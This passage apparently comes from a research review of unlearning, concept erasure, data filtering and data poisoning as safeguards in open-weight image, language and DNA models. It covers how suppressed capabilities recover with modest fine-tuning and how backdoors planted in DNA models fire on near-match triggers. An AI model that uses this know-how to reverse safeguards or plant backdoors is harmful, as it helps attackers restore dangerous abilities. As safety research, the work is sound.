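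In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, with about a billion parameters, unlearning after training gave a ratio of 1.47. Their own method, which repeatedly interrupts ordinary training with steps that make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents, gave 20.36. They applied unlearning to a model that had already trained on filtered data, so the 1.47 does not show that unlearning works well on a model that knows the subject.

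A ratio of 20 means that the model has become harder to train on the class, not that it has lost 20 times as much information about it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that differences in recovery speed can reflect how a model's parameters are arranged as well as what information is missing. Fast recovery is therefore good evidence that a class survived, but slow recovery is weaker evidence that it is gone.

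### How far erasure resembles poisoning

Erasure is most like poisoning when the poisoned data is used to update a model that could already generate the class. UCE is perhaps the erasure method closest to poisoning because it can redirect a word to a different subject, much as training on mislabelled images does. The high recovery rates after UCE suggest that many poisoned models could still generate the class given the right input.

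The comparison is weaker for a model trained from scratch on poisoned data. That model never learned a clean version of the class, and what it did learn depends on how many real examples were in the data. Poison can also change every layer of a model, whereas many erasure methods edit only the layers that handle the prompt. ESD-u, which doesn't edit those layers, was harder to reverse than UCE, ESD-x and RECE when tested with a learned word or a picture begun by the original model, but the class still returned in about a third of the pictures.

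One of the erasure tests does not work for poisoned models. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* treats a consistent substitute for the erased class as a sign that the class was destroyed rather than avoided, because avoidance tends to produce more varied images. But a poisoned model may generate cats every time simply because the attacker chose cats as the substitute.

### Suppression as a safeguard

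Some developers want their models to lack a dangerous ability altogether. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) distinguishes this from blocking access to the ability through monitoring or refusals. The main argument for removing the ability is that attackers then have no password to steal or filter to switch off, which matters most when anyone can download the model and change it.

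The simplest approach is to leave the relevant data out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats before training language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to teach them the subject for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. But they could still use such information if it was in the prompt.

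Exclusion has been less reliable for models of biological sequences, where two 2025 studies found that leaving out viral data did not always keep the capability out. One of them, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025), found that recovery was quick in some cases and much harder in others. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a summary of that work by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, adds that the model's predictions are still too modest and unreliable for easy misuse.

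The closest published test of poisoning as a safeguard appears to be another experiment by O'Brien and colleagues. They added documents containing deliberately false information about the hazardous subject to the last stage of training, expecting this to work better than filtering alone. The false documents made the models slightly slower to learn the subject later but did not substantially suppress what they knew. The filtered models often scored higher on tests of the subject afterwards.

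O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess some multiple-choice answers. They also think that the documents, which they had generated one at a time, did not form a coherent set of false beliefs. They cite an earlier proof of concept by Anthropic that succeeded, so the approach may work with better documents. No study seems to have tried it on an image or DNA model. Koilakos and colleagues treat the poisoning of DNA models purely as an attack.

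Spillover is one reason for caution. The backdoors that Koilakos and colleagues planted during pretraining also responded to near matches. After a one-letter change to the CTCF motif or the nullomer, the models still produced the false sequence 26–86% of the time. A safeguard with the same flaw would corrupt harmless sequences that resemble dangerous ones. Glarou and Jaggi's results are more encouraging, since their method harmed medical knowledge far more than general biology knowledge. But it requires control over the training process. Developers have that control, so they have little reason to use poisoned data instead.

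Suppression is also reversible, and every method that Glarou and Jaggi tested was eventually reversed. Even at 20 times the effort, recovery took only about 2 million tokens, or 0.01% of the model's training data. That might deter a casual user, but not somebody with suitable data and modest computing power.

Removing an ability from a model would also take it away from legitimate users. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* gives the example of university virologists, who might benefit from an ability that is dangerous in other hands. A developer who blocks access to the ability, rather than removing it, can make an exception for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) raises the same trade-off between safety and usefulness for data removal, and adds that developers can hardly be sure of finding all the harmful material in such large datasets.

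Poisoning could harm these users more than leaving the subject out of the training data does. A model that has never trained on a subject may give vague or obviously poor answers, while one trained on falsehoods may give confident wrong ones. A developer could warn people about the false information, but an attacker could also learn from the warning what to retrain.
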